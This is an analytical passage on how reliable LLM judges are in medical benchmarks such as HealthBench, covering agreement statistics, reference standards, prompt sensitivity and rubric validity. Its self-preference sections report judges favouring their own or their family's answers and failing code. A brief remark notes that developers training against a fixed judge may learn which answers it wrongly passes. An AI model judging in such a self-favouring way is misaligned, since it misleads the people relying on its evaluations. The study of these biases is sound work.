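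The judges' strictness also changed with the task. Claude was stricter than physicians on the difficult published cases, giving an average of 71% to their 88%, but more generous on the emergency cases, giving 82% to their 78%. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one benchmark and subtract it from scores on another. Likewise, OpenAI's claim about GPT-4.1 on the original HealthBench is little evidence of how well GPT-5.4 judges HealthBench Professional.

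*MedRealMM* is a benchmark of 5,620 online consultations in China in which patients sent photographs or test reports. For the reliability check, three model judges and a panel of physicians marked Claude Opus 4.7's answers to 200 cases, with 1,797 criteria. Agreement (AC1) was 0.81 to 0.83 between each judge and the panel, and 0.87 to 0.89 between judges. Zhou and colleagues call these levels comparable, but the judges consistently agreed more with each other than with the physicians. Adding more judges won't reveal a misunderstanding they all share. The study also gives no figure for agreement between individual physicians, so it can't show whether the judges did as well as another physician would have.

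On average, the judges in that study scored the answers lower than the physicians did, which AC1 does not show. The answers averaged 59.5% under the physicians' labels and between 49.3% and 52.7% under the judges'. A gap of 7 to 10 points would cancel out in a comparison of two models if the judge were equally strict with both. Nobody can tell from this study whether it is, because the physicians marked only one model's answers.

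*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. It introduces PhysAssistBench, in which models help a doctor by searching a patient's record and questioning a simulated patient. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, matched human labels on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. However, the labels came from trained annotators, not physicians, and all the answers came from one model, GLM-5.

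Easier marking probably explains the 95.4% agreement better than lopsided labels do. The judge receives the correct facts from the patient's record, and some items only require the answer to report them accurately. A judge marking advice to a worried patient rarely has such an answer key. Lopsided labels can raise agreement by chance, but GLM-5 passed roughly 70% of the items in the full benchmark, and two raters who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time. The result therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.89.

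Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found a similarly wide range when they reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Only some of the studies reported a comparable measure of agreement with human experts:

| Measure | Studies compared | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
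| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The rows describe different studies and tasks, so the table can't show that one measure is stricter than another. Results within a single study are more informative. In one study, raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78, which fell to 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. A validation sample without altered concepts would have made the judge look dependable.

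### One criterion at a time or one overall verdict

Asking the judge for a single score for the whole answer is cheaper than having it mark each criterion separately. Yan and colleagues tried both methods on their 50 cases. Scores from marking by criterion had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for the single scores.

A model judge can check a single criterion more easily than it can rate a whole reply. Checking whether a reply tells a man with a tight chest to call emergency services requires finding one instruction, while rating the whole reply also requires working out what matters in the case and how many marks to deduct for each omission. In *LiveMedBench*, overall scores clustered towards the high end of the scale, even for answers with serious faults, whereas marking by criterion gave zero to answers with critical errors, such as missing a reason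 not to give a drug.

The review by Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. Judges agreed with experts 89% of the time when checking individual facts in hospital summaries, but only 73% when rating mental health counselling, where the criteria are more subjective. The 19-point diagnostic reasoning task in GRAND-ROUNDS may be another example. It has a detailed rubric, but each judge returned one total for the whole answer, and two of the three proprietary judges came close to the physicians' total less than a third of the time.

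The evidence from *LiveMedBench* is weaker than the two correlations suggest. With only 50 cases, the 95% intervals overlap, running from about 0.31 to 0.71 for marking by criterion and from about −0.02 to 0.50 for the overall verdict. The comparison also seems biased towards marking by criterion, because the physicians had marked the answers against the same criteria. The judge's overall verdicts might correlate better with overall verdicts from physicians.

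Even 0.54 is only a moderate correlation, with the judge's scores accounting for about 29% of the case-to-case variation in the physicians' scores. Random error in the judge's scores largely averages out over a whole benchmark, but not when a developer uses the judge to pick out individual unsafe answers.

### How the reference standard changes the result

Hisada and colleagues got opposite results from two reference standards. For each case in the Japanese test, two physicians who had not worked on it both marked the same existing answer, which came from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6. They agreed with each other at a macro F1 of 0.756, so they disagreed on about one criterion in four. A group of the paper's authors, centred on its physicians, then settled the disagreements to produce an adjudicated reference standard of 997 labels, with 48% of the criteria met.

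All nine judge set-ups agreed more closely with the adjudicated labels than the physicians had agreed with each other. The table shows five of them. Case error is the average absolute difference between the judge's score for a case and the score from the adjudicated labels, and bias is the average signed difference.

| Judge | Macro F1 | Case error, points | Bias, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | 14.4 | −4.6 |
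| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 18.7 | −8.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.847 | 19.7 | −13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | 22.6 | −19.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.795 | 26.1 | −21.9 |
| One physician against another | 0.756 | 23.5 | – |

In English, by contrast, the model judges agreed with individual physicians less than the physicians agreed with each other (0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728). This comparison used 52 cases that overlap with a public set of HealthBench answers labelled by physicians.

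The same judge can score above the physicians' agreement rate when tested against a perfect reference standard and below it when tested against one physician's labels. Suppose every criterion has a right answer, and two equally accurate physicians and the judge all make mistakes independently. For the physicians to agree 76% of the time, each must be right about 86% of the time, since 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. Now take a judge that is right 80% of the time, less often than either physician. Against the reference standard it scores 80%, so it appears better than the physicians at 76%. Against one physician's labels it scores 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 ≈ 72%, so it appears worse.

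The judge is equally good in both comparisons. In the first, the physicians' figure reflects two people's mistakes, while the judge's figure reflects only its own. So if a judge agrees with adjudicated labels more often than physicians agree with each other, that doesn't show that it marks better than a physician.

It is fairer to measure the physicians against the adjudicated labels too. In the Japanese study, one physician in each pair scored 0.858 and the other 0.898, both higher than the best judge's 0.851. This comparison favours the physicians, because the adjudicated labels came from their own. On a yes-or-no criterion, whoever settles a disagreement must side with one of them. If the adjudicators leave the agreed labels alone, the pair's average must be 0.878, halfway between their agreement rate of 0.756 and 1, however carefully either physician worked. The reported average is also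 0.878. A third physician who had no part in the reference standard would provide a better comparison.

The change of reference standard probably doesn't account for the whole difference between the Japanese and English results. If macro F1 is treated as the share of matching labels, the same calculation implies that the English judges were right about 75% of the time and the physicians about 84%. In the Japanese results, the best judge was almost level with the physicians. The English check is small and uses different answers, so it justifies repeating the test but doesn't give a firm estimate of how judges perform on HealthBench.

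Adjudicated labels also have weaknesses. In the Japanese study, the physicians marked the answers in the same session in which they reviewed the rubric, so they may have read the criteria differently from someone who received the finished version. Adjudication doesn't correct most mistakes that both physicians make, because labels they agree on usually aren't checked.

### Why matching physicians is a low standard

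The more physicians disagree with each other, the easier it is for a judge to match their level of agreement. A macro F1 of 0.76 was 0.13 below the physicians' agreement in *LiveMedBench* but would have equalled that of the physicians in the Japanese study. If two physicians' labels were unrelated, a judge that flipped a coin would match them as well as they match each other.

Physicians may disagree because a criterion is vague, the evidence is unsettled, or one of them missed a sentence in a long answer. If their agreement is low, the developer should therefore recheck the rubric before anyone concludes that the judge is good enough.

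The comparison is even easier if the judge only has to match one of several experts. When two physicians disagree on a yes-or-no criterion, any verdict matches one of them. Li and colleagues describe a judge whose verdicts agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time. The same verdicts agreed with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so a report that gave only the first figure would mislead readers.

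A model judge and a physician can also have equal agreement but affect the final score very differently. Some physicians are strict and others lenient, so their differences partly cancel when many of them share the marking. A benchmark usually has one judge, so any consistent error affects every answer. All nine judge set-ups in the Japanese study were stricter than the adjudicated labels. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the physicians on macro F1, but its case scores were 21.9 points too low on average, and its case error was larger than the difference between two physicians. Replacing it with Qwen3.8-27B would raise the average score for the same answers by about 17 points.

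That table also gives a reason to test judges rather than assume that a stronger model marks better. Qwen3.8-27B is small enough to run on one graphics card, yet it had the highest macro F1. Letting it reason before each verdict lowered its score from 0.851 to between 0.820 and 0.825. The top few judges are too close to rank, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.056 below Qwen, a larger gap than chance would explain.

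A judge trained to match physicians' scores can also learn their bad habits. Buckley and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on the 19-point diagnostic task rose from 46% to 61%, and on three of the five tasks it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. But in one case PrecepTron gave the top score, which is meant for a list that contains the correct diagnosis, to a list from GPT-5 that missed it. The patient had a fistula between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. GPT-5 had seen only the first few words of the case and listed three causes of a racing heart. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the judge may have learned this leniency from the physicians.

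Readers of a system card mostly want to know which of two models gives better answers, and researchers can test a judge on that question. Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to re-mark answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. Its marks reproduced the main findings, including that GPT-4 did at least as well as physicians who had only their usual resources. For HealthBench Professional, an equivalent test would ask physicians to mark GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the same conversations, without knowing which model wrote each answer. If Astra's lead on those conversations were about the same under the physicians' marks as under the judge's, the judge's strictness would matter much less.

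## Errors model judges make on clinical answers, and how to limit them

A reported gain is misleading when the judge often marks met criteria as unmet, or the reverse, or when its errors favour one model more often than the other. A judge that takes ten points off every model's score doesn't affect a comparison, because the gap between two models stays the same.

### How errors shrink a gain

Suppose a judge recognises 85% of the criteria that an answer meets and 75% of those it doesn't. It then wrongly returns "met" for the remaining 25% of unmet criteria. If the true share of met criteria is $p$, the judge reports

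$$0.85p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.60p$$

If a model meets 60% of its criteria and the judge gives it 61%, while its successor meets 65% and gets 64%, the reported gain is 3 points instead of the true 5. Each score is off by only one point, so someone checking the judge's average marks would find nothing wrong.

The judge's errors multiply the real gain by the sum of its two recognition rates minus one, here 0.85 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.60. This factor is the same at every level of performance. It also applies to rubrics with unequal points and negative criteria, as long as the judge is equally accurate on every criterion. On HealthBench Professional, a reported gain of 3 points is below the 3.6 needed in an unpaired comparison, so a real improvement could be mistaken for chance.

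A developer that knows both rates can reverse the effect by dividing the reported gain, and its margin of error, by 0.60. This works only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers, which may not be true. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians marked answers from 23 model runs on the same 250 cases. Agreement was poor (macro F1 below 0.6) in 5% to 7% of cases for the three models on which the physicians agreed best, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If some models' answers are harder for physicians to mark, they may also be harder for a model judge to mark.

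### Judging completeness for different reasons

Completeness criteria are the most common type in HealthBench. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three model judges could tell when an answer to a patient left out something important. It used 540 answers from the MedExpert data set, in which clinicians had noted omissions, and 1,281 conversations from HealthBench. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, and none was above 0.56 on MedExpert.

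Even when the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time, and entirely different ones 30.2% of the time. In an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician flagged a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. This case counts as agreement, but a developer who used the judge's comments to improve the answer would leave the clinician's concern unaddressed.

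Answers that only the judge marked incomplete were usually missing details the clinician considered inessential. When only the clinician marked an answer incomplete, the judge's explanation usually didn't mention what was missing.

These results are less damaging to HealthBench than they may appear, because HealthBench's judge only has to look for what physicians have already listed. DeLucia and colleagues mostly left the judge to decide what an answer should contain. When they used the physicians' HealthBench criteria instead, AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. They set this result aside as circular because their reference labels for HealthBench came from GPT-4.1, which had marked prepared answers against the same criteria. The MedExpert results are stronger evidence because they use clinicians' own labels. On MedExpert, checklists written by a model gave an AUC of about 0.50, which is chance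 level, so a checklist alone doesn't help if a model chooses the items.

*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* also found completeness harder to judge than accuracy. In a sample of 640 answers to questions about eyes, the judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist at a kappa of 0.79 on accuracy and 0.44 on completeness. A trainee agreed with the same ophthalmologist at 0.66 on accuracy and 0.57 on completeness, so the judge was closer to the ophthalmologist than the trainee was on accuracy, but further away on completeness.

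To find this error, a developer can have the judge name the omission behind each verdict, then ask a clinician to check both the omission and the verdict.

### Reliable on some criteria, unreliable on others

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with six clinicians on answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The judges and clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

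| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Direction of the other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher than clinicians on 8 criteria |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient than clinicians on 8 criteria |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |

No judge's scores for potential demographic bias matched those of the local clinicians. The judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score, but the clinicians saw problems in some of them. All the judges except GPT-5 also scored irrelevant content too leniently, which is another reason long answers can go unpenalized.

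OpenAI had reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 of HealthBench's agreed behaviours. The judge's task differed between the two tests. Williams and colleagues used one general rubric with a five-point scale for every question, while a HealthBench criterion describes something specific that an answer either contains or doesn't. The contrast is a reason to prefer specific criteria, but not evidence that GPT-5 would fail as a judge on HealthBench.

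Judges also agree with each other more when a criterion concerns explicit wording. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) had three judges look for six kinds of risk in 1,200 answers. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was between 0.53 and 0.71 for risks tied to explicit wording, such as how an answer states a dose or how urgently it sends the patient to a doctor. It was 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medication, meaning drugs that can do serious harm if misused. No physicians took part, so even the higher figures show only that the judges agreed with one another.

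A judge can do very well on one narrow task. The judge in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories and agreed with physicians at a kappa of 0.85. An overall agreement figure for a broad benchmark can combine criteria that are as easy to judge with others on which the judge does little better than chance. Developers should therefore report agreement for each type of criterion.

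### Harshness and leniency

The same model judge can look harsh or lenient depending on which clinician's grades it is compared with. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) examined whether 50 answers showed suitable uncertainty when the question lacked important facts. The stricter of two independent clinicians credited 52% of the answers, and four model judges credited 14 to 32 percentage points more. The evidence that the judges were lenient was weaker when they were compared with the most lenient clinician.

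A judge can also be harsher on positive criteria, which add points, than on negative ones, which subtract them. The judges in Zhou and colleagues' study gave lower scores than the physicians, mostly because they withheld credit on positive criteria. For GPT-5, agreement with physicians (AC1) was 0.77 on positive criteria and 0.92 on negative ones. Some of that gap may come from the measure, since AC1 runs high when one label is rare, and most answers avoid most of the faults that negative criteria describe. But a judge that is strict only about positive criteria would penalise a model whose strength is thoroughness more than one whose strength is avoiding mistakes.

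To check whether a judge's errors are larger for one model than another, physicians need to mark answers from at least two models. A judge that scores one model 8 points too low and the other 3 points too low shifts the difference between their scores by 5 points.

### Missed errors and unsafe advice

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on German hospital documents. In one task, the judges had to find clinical errors in letters written for cancer patients. The best set-up found 90% of the errors experts had marked, and the worst found 13%.

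The set-up that found the most errors also had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, an AC1 of 0.52 compared with a median of about 0.84, so it evidently raised many false alarms. Someone who chose a judge by overall agreement would have rejected it for one that missed more errors. A version of the same model that reasoned before answering raised fewer false alarms but found only 62% of the errors.

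Planting errors is an easy way to test whether a judge catches dangerous advice. A physician takes a good answer and makes one dangerous change, such as multiplying a dose by ten. In the invented case of the man with the tight chest, "call emergency services now" could become "call them if it hasn't passed by tomorrow". The share of planted errors that change the verdict is the judge's detection rate for that kind of danger. The physician should also make harmless changes, to measure how often the verdict changes when it shouldn't.

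### Gaps in medical knowledge

If a criterion requires the correct dose but doesn't state it, the judge has to supply the dose itself. Li and colleagues report in their review that one judge's agreement with experts fell sharply when researchers altered the medical concepts it was checking. The problem is worse when the judge makes the same error as the tested model, because it will mark the error as correct.

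Training a model on medical text does not reliably fix this. In the completeness study, the medically trained OpenBioLLM had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.59 when it had to find omissions itself, no better than Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size. MedGemma, Google's medical model, was the judge that found only 13% of the errors in the German letters.

A judge's medical knowledge also varies with language and place. When Williams and colleagues switched from English to Kinyarwanda, MedGemma's scores moved 0.24 points further from the clinicians' on the five-point scale, and GPT-5's moved 0.12 points further. MedGemma became more lenient and GPT-5 harsher. HealthBench is multilingual, so a judge tested only in English could misgrade many of its conversations. Measuring the judge's agreement with clinicians separately for each language and specialty would reveal this, as would asking the judge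 directly about the medical question behind a criterion.

### Sensitivity to wording and order

A new prompt can change a model judge's marks without making the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones. In the completeness study, Llama 3.3 flagged 27% of the incomplete HealthBench answers with one prompt and 68% with another, which included worked examples and told the model to search for omissions. Its AUC, which measures how well it separates incomplete answers from complete ones, was 0.65 with the first prompt and 0.64 with the second. The second prompt had made the judge more likely to call an answer incomplete, whether or not it was.

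Rewording the criteria seems to matter less. When Hisada and colleagues had their judge mark the same answers twice, 7.3% of the verdicts changed with identical criteria and 10.7% changed with a different translation of the same criteria. These changes largely cancelled out, and edits to wording alone moved the average share of met criteria by less than a percentage point.

When a judge compares two texts side by side, their order can affect its choice. Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of paired discharge summaries, and the judges reversed 17% to 34% of their choices. HealthBench avoids this problem because its judge sees one answer at a time. To measure the other effects, a developer can grade a stored set of answers several times, using two or three versions of the judge's prompt, and report how much the gain changes.

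### Self-preference

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 real questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average.

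The places in the table follow from the study's win rates and rank differences, rounded to one decimal.

| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place the other seven gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
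| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself close to first, while the other judges ranked it slightly below the middle. Claude Opus 5 also favoured itself, but the other judges ranked it highly too. Without the rubric, the average self-preference was almost unchanged at 1.26 places. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced it by about 0.09 places, so hiding the names does little to prevent it. The models may prefer the style and content they would have produced themselves.

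Results were less consistent for scores than for ranks. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of competing answers. Apparently it scores all answers harshly, but its own a little less harshly. Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the answers, so it is unknown whether a model's ranking of its own answers or the other judges' ranking was closer to clinical opinion.

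Ranking eight answers is also a different task from checking one criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference is stronger when a judge compares answers directly, but persists in rubric marking. They had twelve models mark one another on HealthBench. After adjusting for each judge's overall strictness, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points more than the reference did, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave itself almost 11 points more. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no more likely to pass its own failures than those of unrelated models, and Llama 4 Maverick marked itself more harshly than it marked others.

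The reference in that experiment was a majority vote of five models, not including GPT-5, rather than physicians' labels. If GPT-5 correctly credited its own answers with merits that the five missed, the method would count that as bias. The same study's coding test doesn't have this weakness, because running the code shows whether it works. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass failing code of its own as failing code from an unrelated model. Its verdicts were 97% correct overall, so the ratio compares rare mistakes, but those mistakes clearly favoured its own code.

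On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger on negative criteria than on positive ones, and stronger on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. Bias in grading emergency referrals is especially concerning because bad advice can do the most harm in those conversations.

Two medical studies found less self-preference. Buckley and colleagues checked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 on four clinical tasks and found no systematic self-preference. In the Rwandan study, GPT-5's odds of giving an answer a higher rating were 1.23 times as high if the answer came from its own model family. The odds ratio was 1.66 for Gemini and below 1 for MedGemma. For clinicians rating answers written by fellow clinicians, it was 2.65, so human markers can also show favouritism unless they can't tell who wrote the answer.

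### When the developer's own model is the judge

Suppose two models are equally good and each fails to meet 40% of its criteria. If the judge wrongly passes unmet criteria 5 percentage points more often for one developer's model, that model will score 2 points higher than the other (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02).

Self-preference could affect the scores that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, which led Claude Fable 5 by 3.8 points on HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 as the judge. If 40% of criteria were unmet, self-preference could account for the whole lead only if GPT-5.4 wrongly passed unmet criteria 9.5 percentage points more often for Astra than for Fable 5. The 2-point bias in the example would account for about half of the lead. In the same comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.4 points below Fable 5, and the same bias would make its true deficit 2.4 points.

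Evidence from Pombal and colleagues makes a bias of a few points plausible. When GPT-5 was the judge, the gap between its own score and Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifted by 2.6 points in GPT-5's favour, compared with the reference. But GPT-5 was marking its own answers, whereas GPT-5.4 marks those of a later model in its family. GPT-5 did not favour every model in its family, since it marked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 1.5 points lower than the reference did. None of these studies tested GPT-5.4 on Astra's answers, or Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic uses as its judge, on the answers of newer Claude models. Own-family judging could plausibly distort a close contest between developers, though nobody has shown that it has decided one.

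Comparisons between models from the same developer are safer, because any bias in favour of that developer's models should apply to both. Astra's 4.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would be inflated only if the judge, GPT-5.4, favoured Astra more than Sol. That could happen if Astra's style were closer to the judge's, or if OpenAI had trained Astra on feedback from a similar judge.

A developer can have good reasons for using its own model as the judge. It may already have compared that model's marking with physicians', as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. It also controls the version, while a competitor could change or withdraw a judge between releases. Marking in-house avoids sending an unreleased model's answers to a rival, costs less, and keeps new scores comparable with old ones. The developer can still mark the same answers again with someone else's model after the release.

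Li and colleagues found OpenAI models among the judges in 90 of the 134 studies they reviewed, so a bias shared by those models could affect much of the literature. Outside studies therefore aren't necessarily an independent check.

### A second judge

The simplest remedy is to grade the same answers with a second judge from another developer and publish the scores, ranks and gains from both judges. For a comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic models, a judge from a third company would be even better.

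The two judges can score answers differently and still agree on the size of an effect. Hisada and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge in place of Qwen3.8-27B. The judges disagreed on 14% of verdicts, but the average effect of adapting the rubrics to Japan was 3.5 points with one and 3.6 with the other. If Astra's lead were similarly stable under two judges, self-preference would be an unlikely explanation for it. A second judge doesn't raise agreement with physicians, and it can't reveal mistakes that both judges make.

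### Panels, training and prompts

Other remedies are meant to make the marking itself more accurate. The table shows agreement with clinicians before and after each one. For panels, the "before" figure is the best single judge's agreement.

| Remedy | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, weights fitted to clinicians' scores | Criteria matched out of 11, Williams and colleagues | 4 | 5 |
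| Panel, equal weights | Criteria matched out of 11, Williams and colleagues | 4 | 1 |
| Panel of three frontier models | Diagnostic reasoning, Buckley and colleagues | 68% | 44% |
| Training on physicians' scores | Difficult published cases, Buckley and colleagues | 82% | 92% |
| Five scored examples in the prompt | Consultation notes, Buckley and colleagues | 76% | 67% |
| Automatic rewriting of the prompt | Management decisions, Buckley and colleagues | 72% | 63% |

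Panels of judges help less than their popularity suggests. Averaging scores helps if the judges make different errors, but two poor judges can outvote a good one. This happened on the diagnostic reasoning task, where Claude and GPT-5 outvoted Gemini 3.1 Pro, the better judge. A panel still offers some protection against choosing a bad judge, because a developer wouldn't know in advance to trust Gemini. Panels also work better against self-preference than against general inaccuracy. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced but didn't eliminate self-preference on an instruction-following test, and was at least as accurate as its members.

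Of the remedies in the table, training the judge on physicians' marks has the best results. Buckley and colleagues' trained judge improved on its untrained version on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. It beat the three-model panel on two tasks and matched it on three. However, on the emergency cases its kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 even though its raw agreement rose. A trained judge can also pick up leniency from the physicians whose marks it was trained on.

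A judge can't be fairly tested on the same physicians' marks used to train or adjust it. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used 110 cases to calibrate their judge against physicians and a separate 190 to compare models.

### Retrieving evidence

A judge can look up a guideline or drug reference before it marks an answer. This should help where the judge lacks a fact, but not where judge and clinician disagree about what matters. Li and colleagues found such lookups in only six of their 134 studies, and none of the experiments described here compares the same judge with and without them, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The closest evidence is the 95.4% agreement that Du and colleagues reported for a judge given the correct facts from the patient's record, but they didn't test that judge without those facts.

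### Physician review of selected criteria

Physicians can't check every verdict, but they can focus on those where judges disagree. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how models reason about patients' records, a panel of five judges flagged 16% of criteria as contested. If HealthBench Professional has about ten criteria per case, like the original HealthBench, the same rate would give about 840 contested verdicts for each model. A physician spending two minutes on each would need 28 hours to check them.

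Reviewing contested verdicts would also reduce some self-preference. Pombal and colleagues reduced it on their instruction-following test by dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed most. In a medical benchmark, this would probably discard many criteria that need clinical judgement, so it is better to send the disputed criteria to a physician.

Reviewing only the disputed verdicts would miss errors that all the judges share. The five judges in Rwanda hardly disagreed about demographic bias, because none of them detected any. Physicians should also review the verdicts on every high-risk criterion, such as emergency referral or dangerous doses, and a random sample of the verdicts on which the judges agreed. They should do this for both models in a comparison, because correcting the judge's mistakes only on the new model's answers could itself produce a gain.

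### Keeping the judge fixed

Keeping the judge's version, prompt and settings the same stops a change of judge from looking like a change in the model, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. In the Japanese study, changing the judge could shift scores by 17 points.

If a benchmark keeps the same judge, the judge's medical knowledge goes out of date, and developers who train against it for long enough may learn which answers it wrongly passes. A developer that replaces the judge can use both the old and new judges to mark the stored answers of the old and new models, then publish all four scores. Readers can then see how much of a gain came from the model and how much from the change of judge.

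## Whether the rubrics reward good medicine

Even a judge that made no mistakes would grade responses only against the criteria the physicians wrote. If a criterion rewards bad advice, that judge will reward that advice every time, and so will a second judge from another company.

### How physicians write and weight the criteria

Physicians write most HealthBench criteria to fit a single conversation and decide how many points each criterion is worth. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that the physicians give no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another.

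In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) count an average of 11.45 criteria per conversation in HealthBench and 2.16 in HealthBench Professional, the two main tests. One faulty criterion in HealthBench Professional can therefore determine about half of a conversation's score. However, a shorter list is quicker to check. If verdicts were contested at the 16% rate found in *CliniCARE-Bench*, a physician would have about 180 to review for each model, which would take about six hours. With ten criteria per case, there would be 840.

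Some criteria are very broad. In eight of the 79 conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted for Japan, one criterion requires only that the response contain no factually incorrect information, which one of their reviewers called impossible to judge. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, looked at 5,105 HealthBench examples in which two clinicians had judged whether an answer was factually accurate. The clinicians disagreed on 25%, and GPT-4.1 passed 246 of the 451 answers that both clinicians had found inaccurate. A criterion that names a specific fact is easier to apply, but the physician who writes it has to think of that fact in advance.

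### Opinion, evidence and guidelines

Medicine ranks systematic reviews and randomised trials well above one expert's opinion. In July 2025 Mutisya and colleagues, a group of Kenyan authors, objected that HealthBench relies on expert opinion over stronger evidence, neglects tropical diseases and assumes Western clinical practice, according to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). They proposed rubrics based on graded evidence and drew on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines. They did not run an evaluation, so nobody knows how much their rubrics would change any model's score.

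The objection about opinion seems weaker for HealthBench Professional. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts or decisions match a passage in a guideline or similar document. The other 14% could still be correct, and a match may be weak evidence because guidelines are themselves consensus statements.

Kaul and Khurshid regard the close match as a problem. Large studies find that clinicians follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time, partly through ignorance but perhaps also because they adjust treatment to the patient. In one of their examples, an 87-year-old woman's heart drug, diltiazem, was making her legs swell, and the furosemide she took for the swelling was lowering her potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence's medical AI proposed increasing the furosemide, in a plan it called guideline-directed. A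 rubric written straight from the guidelines could give the worse plan more points. This is a single published case that Kaul and Khurshid chose to support their argument, but it is a good reason not to treat guideline text as the final authority.

Guidelines also change after a benchmark's release, and a model that follows the new advice then loses points under the old criterion. Newer models are more likely to know the new advice, so outdated criteria should make progress look smaller than it is.

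### What changed in Japan

The Japanese adaptation is the best available test of how much local practice matters. GPT-5.5 drafted changes to each conversation and criterion, a specialist accepted or rewrote them, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The team adapted at least 335 of the final 1,022 criteria to Japanese practice, changing details such as drugs, screening programmes and emergency numbers.

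For 44 conversations that needed no changes, Hisada and colleagues marked the same answers under a plain translation of the rubric and under the adapted one. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the judge marked the same criteria twice. In one conversation about chest pain, the original user wrote in Brazilian Portuguese, and the rubric gave 9 points for naming Brazil's emergency numbers. None of 54 answers to the Japanese version earned those points under the translated rubric, but 48 did once the criterion was changed to 119, Japan's ambulance number. The score for one Claude Opus 5.5 answer rose from 51% to 84%.

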